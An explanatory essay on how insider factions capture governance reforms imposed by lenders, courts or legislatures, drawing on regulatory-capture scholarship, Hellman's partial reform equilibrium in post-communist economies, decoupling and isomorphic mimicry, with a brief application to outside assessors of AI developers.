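# How insider factions capture governance reforms imposed from outside

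## What capture of an imposed reform is

A governance reform changes who holds power in an organisation or a state, or how those who hold it answer for their decisions. Many such reforms come from outside, as when a lender attaches them to a loan, a court orders them, or a legislature or regulator writes them into law. The people who run the organisation must then carry out the reform, and some of them usually benefit from the arrangement it is supposed to end. These insiders capture the reform when they carry out part of it and turn that part to their own use. Political scientists and economists have written about capture since the 1950s, but mostly about related problems: industries that capture their regulators, firms that capture states, and local elites that capture local programmes.

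In a hypothetical case, a development bank lends money to a state-owned electricity company whose board consists of its own senior managers. The loan agreement requires a new board of seven independent directors, with the stated aim of stopping managers from steering contracts to suppliers they have ties with. The company meets the deadline, rewriting its statutes and appointing seven people who hold no job there. But the chief executive and the head of procurement choose friends, including a retired colleague, two old classmates and a lawyer who works for one of the suppliers. The new board approves whatever the managers put before it, and the same suppliers keep winning contracts. When a journalist asks about the contracts, the managers can reply that an independent board approved them.

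The bank is the outside party here: it presses for the reform without running the company. The insiders are the people who do run it, and they need not agree with one another. The finance director may well want an honest board, because inflated contracts wreck her accounts. The chief executive and the head of procurement live off those contracts, and together they form a faction, a group of insiders with a shared stake. What they did to the reform counts as capture because it passes three tests, all of them necessary:

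1. The insiders adopted the reform only in part.
2. A faction with a stake in the old arrangement steered which part.
3. The result serves that faction, against the reform's stated purpose.

### What it takes to prove it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers of regulation infer capture from little more than an industry doing well. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence and argument could refute, and to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They call meeting all these requirements the "gold standard" for diagnosing capture.

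The standard carries over to imposed reforms with one large change, which is that the reform's stated purpose takes the place of the public interest. Engstrom (2013) points out that the usual definition of capture presupposes some conception of the public interest, and so commits its users to a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter, writing in the online publication ProMarket, proposed avoiding this problem by using the purpose of the statute as the yardstick. That yardstick is easier to find for an imposed reform, which usually comes with a loan agreement, a judgment or a law that states its purpose. But the stated purpose is what the outside party wanted, which may not be what the public needed. Lenders sometimes impose bad reforms, and a faction that captures one may leave everybody better off by accident. A finding of capture therefore doesn't settle whether the reform deserved to succeed.

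To show partial adoption, an investigator has to compare what the outside party required with what the insiders did, provision by provision. The comparison has to cover practice as well as the statutes. The electricity company has its seven directors on paper, but they are not independent, and an investigator can discover that only by examining their histories and votes.

Steering is the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence of what particular people did: who proposed the seven names, who struck others off the list, what the managers wrote to each other about it. A motive or a knowing remark is not enough. Carpenter and Moss cite Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroads. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads'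 views and to shield them from public anger. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. Similarly, an email in which the chief executive boasts that the new board will be harmless would be evidence only of what he expected until someone checked what the board did.

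Benefit is easier to find, but it doesn't prove capture, because every policy moves money or power around and nearly always has winners. Those winners may have benefited through coincidence, a mistake, bureaucratic drift, or a reform that serves the public and also happens to suit them. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his own chapter of the same volume, Carpenter points out that decades of research found agency decisions to correlate with industry's wishes, but few of those studies could rule out that the public's interest and industry's had coincided. Suppose only two firms in the country make transformers. They would keep winning the electricity company's contracts even under an honest board, so the investigator has to ask what the contracts would have looked like if the managers had not picked the directors.

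This standard is hard to meet, and Carpenter and Moss accept that some real cases will go undiagnosed because of it. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, and even there they find proof of industry action elusive. The standard may be even harder to meet for imposed reforms, since the suspected insiders often keep the records. Many cases will therefore end with a pattern that fits capture but no proof that insiders steered the reform, and it is better to say so than to overstate the finding.

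Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new one, and weak when regulation still does some net good despite the industry's influence. The distinction is useful for reforms too. For example, a board filled with insiders' friends still does the bank some good if it publishes audited accounts for the first time.

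### Four outcomes that look similar

If the managers tell the bank that they will not accept an independent board and will do without the loan, they have refused the reform. They have adopted nothing that they could capture, and the bank at least knows that the reform was rejected.

Lack of capacity is harder to distinguish from capture, because it can produce the same board. A small country may have few people who can read a utility's accounts and have no connection to the utility. The difference is whether the managers passed over qualified strangers to appoint their friends. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, likewise distinguishes a captured state from a badly run one by some intent and action on the captors' part. A faction can also create incapacity. Dávid-Barrett lists cutting the national audit office's budget among the methods of captor elites, which leaves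 the office too poor to do audits. An investigator who finds a weak institution should therefore ask whether a faction weakened it. But a lasting gap between formal rules and daily work, which sociologists call decoupling, can open without any faction causing it.

A change to a proposed reform is an honest compromise if it is made before the parties settle the terms and the outside party knows what it is giving up. Say the bank asks for seven independent directors, the company argues that it needs managers on the board, and they settle on four. A company that then appoints four independent directors has carried out the whole reform, because the reform is what the parties agreed, not what the bank first asked for. But captors can work on a rule while officials are drafting it as well as when they apply it. Dávid-Barrett, following Carpenter and Moss, calls the first statutory capture and the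 second agency capture. If the managers slip in a definition of "independent" that means only "not currently on the payroll", and the bank does not see what that allows, the faction has already begun to steer the reform.

Local adaptation departs from the letter of the reform but serves its purpose better. For example, the bank's template may call for directors from outside the industry. The company may find that such directors approve anything an engineer tells them, and improve the board by giving two of the seats to engineers from a foreign utility. Every faction will describe its own changes as adaptation to local conditions, so that description is weak evidence. The test is whether the contracts start going to better bidders.

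### Who captures whom

The word "capture" refers to several concepts, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who captures what in each.

In regulatory capture, firms gain control of the agency or rules meant to restrain them. The modern idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate it mainly with that idea. Stigler had in mind firms that use the state to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add what they call corrosive capture, where the industry gets rules softened or left unenforced. In both kinds of regulatory capture, the captors are outside the body they capture. When a reform is imposed from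 outside, the captors are inside the organisation and gain control of the demand made of it. The two situations are similar when a regulator leaves firms to carry out its rules themselves.

State capture is a wider concept than capture of an imposed reform. In *Seize the state, seize the day*, a 2000 World Bank paper on the former communist countries, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used the term for firms shaping a state's laws and policies through private payments to officials and politicians. They distinguished it from influence, in which firms shape laws and policies without such payments, and from administrative corruption, in which firms pay bribes to get around existing laws.

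Their evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Hellman and Kaufmann summarise the results in *State Capture in Transition*, a statement to South Africa's judicial inquiry into state capture. In countries with a lot of capture, the firms that practised it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while business as a whole grew at less than half the rate of business in low-capture countries. These associations are based on managers' survey answers about a delicate subject, and they cannot by themselves show that capture caused the slow growth. They matter for imposed reforms because the high-capture countries also tended to have only partly liberalised and privatised. When the winners from a half-finished reform keep it half-finished, Hellman calls the result a partial reform equilibrium.

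Later writers broadened the definition. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, describes how political scientists came to count political leaders and parties as captors alongside firms. Dávid-Barrett observes that in such cases officeholders may bend the rules for their own benefit, with no third party paying anyone. This closely resembles the electricity company case, except that a state can be captured without anyone having tried to reform it.

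Elite capture usually refers to local programmes. A central government or a donor hands a school or welfare scheme to local governments, and the local rich divert it. Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, modelled how this could work through ordinary elections. Two parties compete for the votes of the poor, the middle class and the rich. Informed voters judge the parties by their policies; uninformed voters respond to campaign spending; and only the rich have a lobby that pays for campaigns. A party that wants to win then behaves as if it cared about each class in proportion to its informed voters, except that the rich get a bonus. The weight on each rich citizen's welfare is

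*a* + *l* × *x* × *G*

where *a* is the share of the rich who are informed, *l* the share of them who pay into the lobby, *x* the power of campaign money to win votes, and *G* the party's chance of winning. If every voter is informed, *x* falls to zero and the bonus disappears.

An old presumption, dating back to the American founders, holds that small governments are easier to capture than large ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee modelled the question and found no general answer. A better-organised local elite and worse-informed local voters tend to increase capture at the local level, but other features of elections can reduce it. In one version of the model, decentralisation raises capture in very unequal districts and lowers it in more equal ones. They did not test the model against data, and they say the question needs empirical work. In the case relevant here, a wealthy class captures a local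 government, though the rich in the model never hold office. Where the rich do hold office, and a donor has imposed rules on how the village council must spend the money, elite capture and capture of an imposed reform are the same thing.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the company's chief engineer sincerely believes that outside directors will delay urgent repairs and cause blackouts. She gets the managers to agree to show the board contracts only after they are signed, which makes the reform largely ineffective. If she gains nothing from the old arrangement, this is principled obstruction rather than capture, whether or not it is harmful or right.

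The case is harder if the engineer also owns a share in a repair firm, because people often sincerely hold beliefs that they profit from. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar problem, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, where regulators absorb an industry's way of thinking and may not notice. They still require evidence that firms set out to shape that climate of opinion for their own benefit. By that standard the engineer might not be responsible for capture, since she believes she is protecting the public. Her case is easier to decide when capture is measured against the reform's stated purpose. Whatever she thinks of the bank's reform, she knows she is departing from it, she chose which part to drop, and she profits. The board has therefore been captured, although her good faith is relevant to how she should be judged.

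Insiders' good faith can also be tested by examining provisions where their stated belief and their interest would lead to different rules. An engineer who worries about blackouts will exempt emergency repairs from review but let the board examine office furniture purchases. If the furniture is exempt too, worry about blackouts was not the reason for the exemptions.

The opposite case is a faction that carries out the reform in full because it hurts a rival. The finance director fights for and wins seven truly independent directors because she expects them to bring down the head of procurement. Her motive is selfish, but the company has adopted the whole reform and it does what the bank wanted, so the case fails two of the three tests for capture.

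Economists have described something similar in regulation. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1987 that American workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and concluded that some firms were using the rules to prey on others. Carpenter and Moss think such statistics cannot support so large a conclusion. Even if the conclusion were right, a rule that makes factories safer would still serve its purpose when it ruined some firm's competitor. The verdict on the finance director changes only if the new board scrutinises procurement's contracts but approves hers without scrutiny. Then the company has adopted only part of the reform, and she has steered it. If she goes further and regularly uses the board against colleagues without changing its rules, she has given it a new purpose, which political scientists call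 conversion.

### Third-party mandates

The bank in the invented case tried to change who governs the company. It could instead have required the company to let an outside firm inspect it. Such a requirement is a third-party mandate, which is a rule or binding commitment that someone other than the company or the state must check the company. The outside organisation that does this is the assessor, though laws and companies more often use "auditor", "verifier" or "evaluator".

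In the common arrangement, the company hires its own assessor. McAllister's *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* describes regulators that require firms to engage independent third parties to verify the firms' data and decide whether they have complied. McAllister favours wider use of the method because agencies lack the resources to do the monitoring themselves. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, makes a similar case in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, citing more frequent checks, more complete data, and assessors who can work in countries where the agency's own inspectors cannot easily go. It also calls such programmes a partial privatisation of the public task of enforcing the law.

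The terms used for the electricity company also apply to AI developers. If a legislature required the developers of the most capable AI models to admit outside assessors, the legislature would be the outside party and the people who run each developer would be the insiders. Some of them might welcome the assessors, and others might have a lot to lose. The three tests would be the same: whether the developer adopted all or only part of the requirement, who chose the part, and whether the result served those people against the purpose written in the law. The one difference is that a faction can try to influence the assessor as well as weaken the requirement. A company that selects and pays its own assessor has an obvious means of influence.

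## Partial reform and the people who gain from stopping there

The electricity company's managers put up with a new board because they could make it harmless. Insiders sometimes go further and welcome the first part of a reform because it makes them rich, then fight the rest to protect those gains. Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) describes how this pattern led to a partial reform equilibrium in the former communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, which spent the 1990s replacing central planning with markets.

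### The J-curve and its failed predictions

When Hellman wrote, most scholars expected the threat to reform to come from the people it hurt. They pictured the effects of reform as a J-curve, in which living standards fall before rising above their starting point. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called the dip the "valley of transition". Closing inefficient factories puts people out of work and ending subsidies raises prices, while the gains from a working market take years to arrive.

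A democratic government in the valley asks voters to accept losses now in exchange for a promise, but it cannot guarantee that it or its successors will keep that promise. The losses also fall on particular groups, such as workers in subsidised industries, while low inflation and a stable currency benefit everybody a little, so the groups with the most to lose have the strongest reason to organise. If that is right, politicians will put off radical reform, and any who attempt it will lose the next election to someone who undoes it. Scholars therefore advised reformers to shield the government from the losers until the reform had produced enough winners to defend it.

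Hellman compared these expectations with the record up to the mid-1990s, and most of them failed. The countries that reformed furthest lost less output than the ones that went halfway. Leaders who faced frequent elections reformed more than leaders who were secure in office. Poland, a celebrated case of radical reform, had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997. Voters did punish reformers, removing governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but the new governments kept the reforms. The World Bank scored each country from 0 to 1 on how far it had freed domestic prices, foreign trade and private business. Between 1989 and 1994, scores fell in only two countries, Bulgaria and Slovakia, from 0.9 to 0.8. Unemployment fits the J-curve better. It was higher in reforming countries than in countries that hardly reformed, though deeper reform did not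 clearly mean higher unemployment.

Most of the people who obstructed reform had gained from it. Managers who had become owners of their enterprises stripped the assets. Bankers opposed the fight against inflation because they were making fortunes in disordered financial markets, and local officials kept competitors out of their regions. They all wanted reform to stop where it was, though none of them wanted to return to central planning.

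### The winners' curve

A half-reformed economy has free markets in some places and state controls in others, and anyone who can trade across the boundary can make a lot of money. Economists call this income a rent because it comes from a privileged position and would disappear under open competition. Some managers, for example, borrowed from the state at subsidised rates meant to keep their factories running, then lent the money out at high interest. Where governments had freed prices but left monopolies intact, the monopolists could charge more.

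Suppose a manager can buy a million barrels of oil at a controlled price of $5 a barrel, while the world price is $20. As long as he has to sell at home, he makes nothing. Once the government frees exports, he sells abroad and keeps $15 million. If it then frees domestic prices as well, he has to pay $20 a barrel and his margin disappears. The economy as a whole gains from that last step, but his share of the gain is only $1 million.

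| Rules in force | Buys at | Sells at | Rent | Share of general gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled prices, no exports | $5 | $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free exports, controlled prices | $5 | $20 | $15 million | 0 | $15 million |
| Free exports, free prices | $20 | $20 | 0 | $1 million | $1 million |

So the manager supports free exports but blocks free prices. If the government had freed both on the same day, he would have ended up $1 million better off than he was at the start. Because the government freed exports first, he already has the $15 million, and freeing prices would now cost him $14 million of it.

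Hellman's rule is that winners oppose a step as long as the rent they would lose exceeds their share of the general gain. In symbols, a winner backs the step only if

*s* × *G* > *R*

where *G* is what the whole economy gains from the step, *s* is the winner's share of it, and *R* is the rent he gives up. For free prices the manager compares $1 million with $15 million. The comparison changes if he has to share the rent. Suppose twenty managers split the $15 million and each still expects $1 million from free prices. Each then has a rent of only $750,000 to lose, and all twenty should want the reform finished.

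The winners' income over time follows the J-curve upside down. It climbs steeply while the first reforms open gaps between the free and controlled parts of the economy, and falls as later reforms close them. The winners push reform forward until their income peaks, at a point Hellman labels *t*₁, and then have a reason to veto every further step. They can often do so because a reform consists of many separate decisions, most of them made between elections. Voters have to wait for the next election, but a handful of rich people can lobby over each decree as it comes up.

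Where a government reforms comprehensively from the start, the curve is flatter because fewer gaps open. Hellman concedes in a footnote to *Winners Take All* that such countries still have some gaps, because a government can free prices overnight but needs years to break up a monopoly, and people can make fortunes in the meantime. In another footnote, he allows that a very restrictive state may be able to make partial reform work by separating its free markets from its controlled ones, which is a common explanation of China's success.

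Åslund, Boone and Johnson (2001), in *Escaping the Under-Reform Trap*, calculate that in 1992 Ukraine's export commodities, mainly metals, sold at home for about a tenth of the world price. People who could export them made some $4.1 billion in rents, or 20 percent of the country's GDP. In Russia, which also had oil, the figure was $24 billion, or 30 percent of GDP. Cheap credit was another source of rents. In 1993 the Ukrainian state lent to favoured borrowers at 20 percent a year while prices rose by 10,155 percent, so anyone who repaid after a year gave back little more than 1 percent of the loan's real value.

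The same people can support one part of a reform and oppose another, so a single turning point is a simplification. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee (2000), both then officials at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describe this pattern in *Political Economy of Stalled Reforms*. In the early 1990s the new rich lived off subsidies and cheap credit, which fed inflation. By 1995 the key groups in Russia owned large banks that lent to the government at high interest rates, and they came to support tight monetary policy. They also supported privatisation, since they could buy state assets cheaply. But they still opposed open competition and an even-handed rule of law, which would have ended their monopolies and their privileged access to officials.

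### The evidence by group of countries

If Hellman is right, partial reform should bring the largest gains to a few people and the largest losses to everyone else. To test this, he left out the countries affected by war and sorted the rest into four groups by their World Bank scores. He then measured how uneven each country's reform was, using ratings from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) of progress in nine areas, including privatisation, banking and competition policy. For each country he calculated the variance of these ratings, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The variance is low if a country has reformed everything or nothing, and high if it has freed trade but left its monopolies alone. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it.

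| Group | Variance of reform scores | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP, 1989 to 1994 | Average changes of chief executive to end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | Low | 18% | 19.4% | Just over 3.5 |
| High intermediate | High | 43% | 35.2% | Just over 3.5 |
| Low intermediate | High | 53% | 43% | 1 or fewer |
| Slow reformers | Low | 30% | 28.3% | 1 or fewer |

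The two middle groups did worst on both inequality and output, behind even the countries that had barely reformed. In Russia the Gini coefficient doubled and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Hellman also found that countries with more political rights had reformed further (a correlation of 0.78), as had countries with broader governing coalitions (0.72). He argues that this is because a government that has to answer to the losers can restrain the winners, which contradicts the J-curve advice to insulate governments from the losers.

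Hellman writes that the figures on inequality "cannot support any causal claims", and he says much the same about turnover of governments. In a footnote to *Winners Take All*, he adds that the variance measure treats a one-point improvement in banking as equal to one in privatisation, and is too rough for sophisticated statistical tests. The middle groups may also have started from worse positions. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee mention more years under communism, too much heavy industry and greater distance from Western Europe, although they think such handicaps matter less over time. Turnover also doesn't follow the same pattern as the other measures. The high intermediate reformers changed leaders about as often as the advanced ones, but their reforms were uneven and their inequality rose by 43 percent.

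These figures meet the first of the three tests for capture, since they show that countries adopted reform in part. They also suggest who benefited, but they don't measure steering. Hellman names groups that blocked particular measures, but he could not measure how much power the winners had, so he used the openness of the political system as a stand-in.

### A test of both models

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the two models against each other with data on 25 post-communist countries between 1989 and 1999. He judged reform by its results, using inflation for the short term and real income per head for the long term. If losers are the danger, democracy, short-lived governments and high unemployment should be associated with bad results. If winners are the danger, democracy should improve results, and long-serving leaders should do worse because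 the winners have had time to entrench themselves.

Democracy did help. Slantchev's estimates for a typical country imply inflation of around 55 percent under democracy and over 110 percent under authoritarian rule. Income per head would be a little under 24 percent below its 1987 level under democracy and about 32 percent below it under authoritarian rule. Coalitions also helped, with expected inflation of 42 percent under a four-party government compared with 88 percent under a one-party government. High unemployment went with lower inflation and better growth, the opposite of what the J-curve implies. Only leaders' time in office supported the J-curve, since longer-lasting executives had better results. But that effect was weak in democracies, where governments are most exposed to angry losers and stability ought to matter most.

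Slantchev considers the evidence "overwhelmingly" in favour of Hellman's model. It counts heavily against the J-curve but is much weaker as evidence that winners block reform. He thought the winners' influence almost impossible to measure across countries and left it out, and he accepts that the mechanism cannot be identified from national figures. Inflation is also an awkward measure of reform, because Russia's winners wanted low inflation after 1995. A government could reduce inflation with their support and leave every monopoly in place. Slantchev reports that the EBRD's reform ratings, which measure reform more directly, supported the same conclusions for the shorter period they cover.

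Later theory helps to explain why coalitions did well. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, Gehlbach and Malesky (2010) show with a formal model that reform can speed up when more people can veto it, contrary to what one would expect. Extra vetoes weaken special interests that prefer an inefficient version of the reform, and they also make a reform harder to undo later. In an earlier version, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), they reported support for a related argument in data from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

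### The under-reform trap

In several countries, reform stalled even though the losers could vote, which is a problem for Hellman's remedy of giving them more say. Åslund and colleagues explain these cases with what they call an under-reform trap, which has economic and electoral parts.

The economic half is a vicious circle. High taxes and officials demanding bribes drive firms into the unofficial economy. Tax revenue falls, so the state can't pay for courts and policing, and it demands more from the remaining taxpayers. More firms then decide that operating legally isn't worth it. Between 1989 and 1995, the unofficial economy grew from 12 to 49 percent of total output in Ukraine and from 12 to 42 percent in Russia. In Poland, which reformed fast, it shrank from 16 to 13 percent.

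Giving the losers from partial reform a vote does not restrain the winners if no strong party offers to finish the reform. Åslund and colleagues find that in Russia, Ukraine and Moldova, discontent with the half-reformed economy kept the old communist parties at roughly 20 to 30 percent of the vote. In Russia and Ukraine, the communists could block reform laws with help from other parties. Voters who feared them backed whichever rival was best organised. Politics became a contest between communists and business magnates, both of whom wanted a state with plenty of favours to hand out.

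Åslund and colleagues also warn against exaggerating how stable the arrangement was. The original rents had dwindled by 1996, but the people who had collected them stayed powerful and found new ones. Bulgaria seems to have escaped it after hyperinflation in 1996–97 led voters to replace the government. Russia's financial crash ruined many of the magnates, and budget and tax reforms followed.

### The executive and civil society

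Hellman's model has two main actors, winners and losers. Sophia Mård, in a 2018 essay for E-International Relations, argues that it needs three for Russia: the winners, the executive and civil society. A ruler may deliberately stall reform and use the rents to keep powerful people loyal. In her account, Vladimir Putin also arbitrates among the winners, which stops them from fighting over the proceeds. A businessman who came to favour reform would have to keep quiet, because speaking up alone would look disloyal. People outside this circle have few legitimate ways to press for change, and the opposition is divided about what it wants. If Mård is right, the faction includes the president, and an investigator who looked only at businessmen might miss the person who mostly directs it.

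Robinson (2001), in *The myth of equilibrium*, doubts that the winners stopped reform in Russia between 1992 and 1998. He blames officials who had little control over the economy and could not manage the state's slide towards fiscal crisis, which would make the stalled reform a case of incapacity rather than capture. *Russian Dilemmas* (1997), an article in the *American Economic Review*, lends this some support, estimating that Russian governments may have collected only about 65 percent of the taxes due in 1996. But the explanations overlap, because the winners contributed to the revenue shortfall. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee report that many governments in the region granted them tax exemptions and even tolerated evasion, especially in return for money.

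### How far outsiders imposed these reforms

The post-communist reforms were largely domestic. Governments in the region decided to abandon central planning, and they fought over each step with their own parliaments, voters and businessmen. Hellman's model includes no lender or foreign government, but outsiders were involved in the reforms. *Russian Dilemmas* describes a sequence "urged on Russia" at the start of the 1990s, which was to free prices, turn state enterprises into corporations, and then privatise them. The IMF and other lenders used conditionality, which means giving money or membership in exchange for promised reforms. The European Union offered membership, and Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee believe this spurred reform in the countries with a prospect of joining.

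Those countries were mostly the ones that reformed furthest, which complicates Hellman's comparison. Their governments may have restrained the winners because voters could punish them, or because they wanted to join the European Union. Slantchev tried to account for the Union's influence by including each country's trade with it in his analysis. He found a borderline link between that trade and inflation, and none with growth. He suspects that the Union's real influence came from its insistence on democracy. Trade is a poor measure of the pressure to qualify for membership, so his results don't settle which explanation is right.

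The model also helps predict what insiders will want once a reform imposed from outside is under way. The oil manager gains and loses the same amounts whether his own government or a foreign lender proposed freeing exports. The model is less useful for judging how much outside pressure would change his mind. In the illustration, someone would have to make free prices worth $14 million more to him personally. A loan to the government doesn't do that, unless he stands to lose a comparable amount when the lender withholds it. He also has a strong incentive to help the government free exports first and then neglect the harder condition, especially if the lender is likely to pay anyway. Havrylyshyn and Odling-Smee, whose employer was one of the lenders, acknowledge that strong loan conditions work best when the authorities already want the reform.

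Reform can still stop halfway when an outside party promotes it. Galiani, Torre and Torrens (2015), in *International Organizations and Structural Reforms*, built a model in which international organisations promote reform while domestic politicians have incentives to reverse it. A country in their model can carry out a full and lasting reform, settle into a partial but lasting one, or alternate repeatedly between reform and reversal.

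A partial reform equilibrium therefore counts as the capture of an imposed reform only if an outside party required the missing step and a faction blocked it. For example, a government might promise the IMF that it will free oil prices and then let its exporters stop it. If the government never made that promise, the exporters have captured a domestic reform, even if they are just as rich and the public is just as badly off. Structural adjustment in Africa is a closer match because lenders set out the required steps in loan agreements.

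## Adopting the form of a reform without the practice

A lender that writes the steps of a reform into a loan agreement still has to find out whether the borrower has taken them. Some steps are easy to check. In the electricity company case, the development bank can read the new statutes and confirm that the board has seven members in an afternoon. Finding out whether those members are independent takes far longer, and the managers decide which files to hand over. Insiders who know this can make the changes the bank can easily check and leave everything else as it was. Adopting the visible form of a reform without the practice it was meant to bring is called formal compliance.

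Whether formal compliance pays depends on how likely the outside party is to look behind the form. Suppose an honest board would cost the managers $2 million a year, and losing the loan would cost them $5 million a year. New statutes cost them next to nothing. They gain from faking the reform as long as

*p* × *L* < *R*

where *p* is the chance that the bank finds out and withdraws the loan, *L* is what the managers then lose, and *R* is what the real reform would cost them. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss is $500,000, and faking is much the better choice. The bank would need more than a 40 percent chance of catching them before honesty paid.

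### Decoupling

The best-known explanation of the gap between form and practice involves no scheming. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures, meaning offices, policies and procedures, because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to operate. Sociologists had previously explained these structures as an efficient way to coordinate complicated work. The structures help an organisation obtain loans, donations and investment, and defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not they improve its work.

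General rules often fit particular jobs badly. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit a school's pupils. If the school rejected the curriculum, it would lose support. Admitting that the curriculum doesn't work, or promising to reform it, would discredit the school as it stands. Meyer and Rowan think organisations usually find it easier to leave the rules in place and let staff work as they see fit, which they called decoupling.

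Decoupled organisations avoid measuring their results so that the gap between form and practice doesn't show. Hospitals, for example, track treatment and try to ignore cure rates. Outsiders help hide the gap because they have also put their confidence in the structure and would rather overlook what doesn't fit. A bank official who recommended the loan to the electricity company has little wish to discover that its new board is a sham.

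Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has turned out a defective graduate. Governance resembles schooling in this respect, since nobody can see directly what an honest board would have decided. Their article is theoretical, though, and illustrates its propositions without testing them.

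*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice, where nobody follows the rules, from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the rules to no purpose. Bromley and Powell consider the second more common and more consequential now that organisations are under pressure to show that they do what their policies say. Organisations with the second gap add internal structures to monitor activities whose value nobody can establish, reform continually, and divert resources from their main goals.

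Suppose the electricity company's directors really are independent and insist on three bids for every large contract, but the suppliers know one another and take turns submitting the lowest bid. Everyone at the company follows the rules, yet it still pays too much. The bank would find no gap between its requirements and the directors' conduct. The problem is the reform's design, so the managers have not captured the reform unless they persuaded the bank to adopt the three-bid rule because they knew the suppliers could rig the bids.

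In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) found both kinds of gap among American charities. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities around San Francisco about strategic planning, a business practice that funders often demand. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some were unwilling to carry out their plan or lacked the skill to do so. Others planned routinely but could not connect the planning to their mission.

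The reasons for a gap between policy and practice can also differ among organisations that face the same demand. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Where a company's units each responded on their own, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

### Governments that look reformed

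In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews applied a similar idea to governments in poor countries and called it isomorphic mimicry. "Isomorphic" means having the same shape, and "mimicry" is a term from biology, where some harmless snakes are safer because they have the colouring of venomous ones. A government can likewise gain by copying the laws and agencies of well-run states, whether or not the copies work. For example, it passes a model procurement law and opens an anti-corruption commission, and its lenders record progress.

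Pritchett and his colleagues argue that adopting the form of a reform without the practice can keep a state weak for years. Donors reward governments for resembling the model, so an official who invents a clumsy but effective local solution may get less support than one who copies a foreign law that doesn't work. The money keeps arriving, and neither side has to confront the failure. They also describe a separate problem, premature load bearing, in which outsiders ask a new institution to do more than it can and it fails. A customs service that collapses under a system designed for a much richer country lacks capacity, and its managers may have wanted the reform to succeed.

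Budgeting is a good place to look for mimicry because donors have graded countries' budget systems in detail. The main set of grades comes from the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme (PEFA), which a group of donors designed to judge how safely aid could pass through a government's own accounts. Andrews (2013), in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development*, used these grades to compare kinds of reform and found that governments scored higher on having laws and procedures than on applying them. They were also better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and better at tasks that a few central officials could do than at tasks spread across many agencies. De Renzio, Andrews and Mills (2011), in *Does Donor Support to Public Financial Management Reforms in Developing Countries Work?*, found a similar pattern in the same grades. They also found that countries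 receiving more donor support for budget reform had better systems, but the association was small.

The pattern makes sense if governments do what donors can easily see, but the visible steps also tend to need fewer people. A handful of economists in a finance ministry can write a three-year spending plan, whereas keeping to it requires officials in every ministry to stop ordering things the budget doesn't cover. The grades show that adoption was partial, but they would be the same whether insiders were obstructing the later steps or the government lacked trained accountants in the provinces.

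Grades from a single year cannot show whether practice is catching up either. In *Buying Better Governance*, De Renzio (2011) followed 16 aid-dependent countries from 2001 to 2007 on 11 measures, grouped into the transparency of the budget, its connection to policy, and control over spending. Half the countries improved, while the rest stayed the same, got worse or showed no clear trend. In Mozambique, changes in control and accountability offset better transparency and closer links to policy, as one would expect from mimicry. Zambia fits less well, because it improved overall but got worse on transparency, supposedly one of the easier parts.

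Donors had raised their yearly funding for budget reform from $170 million in 1997 to $1.6 billion in 2007. Yet across the 16 countries, dependence on aid was essentially uncorrelated with success. The amount of technical assistance also mattered less than how donors delivered it and how many channels the aid came through. Economic and political stability helped, as did a government that wanted the reform. Where these conditions are missing, De Renzio describes what the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle calls "ventriloquism". Donors make clear what they expect to hear, and governments learn what to say and do to keep the aid coming. With only 16 countries and six years of data, these findings are suggestive at best.

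The way a lender scores its own projects may encourage governments to adopt reforms in form only. *Making Public Sector Reforms Work* (Bunse and Fritz 2012) reviewed the World Bank's public sector reform projects between 2000 and 2010 and found that the Bank had rated about 75 percent of them at least moderately satisfactory. But the Bank's evaluation office had observed overall progress on public sector reform in only 47 percent of the country programmes it reviewed. The two figures measure different things, since a project can meet its own narrow goals without changing the wider government.

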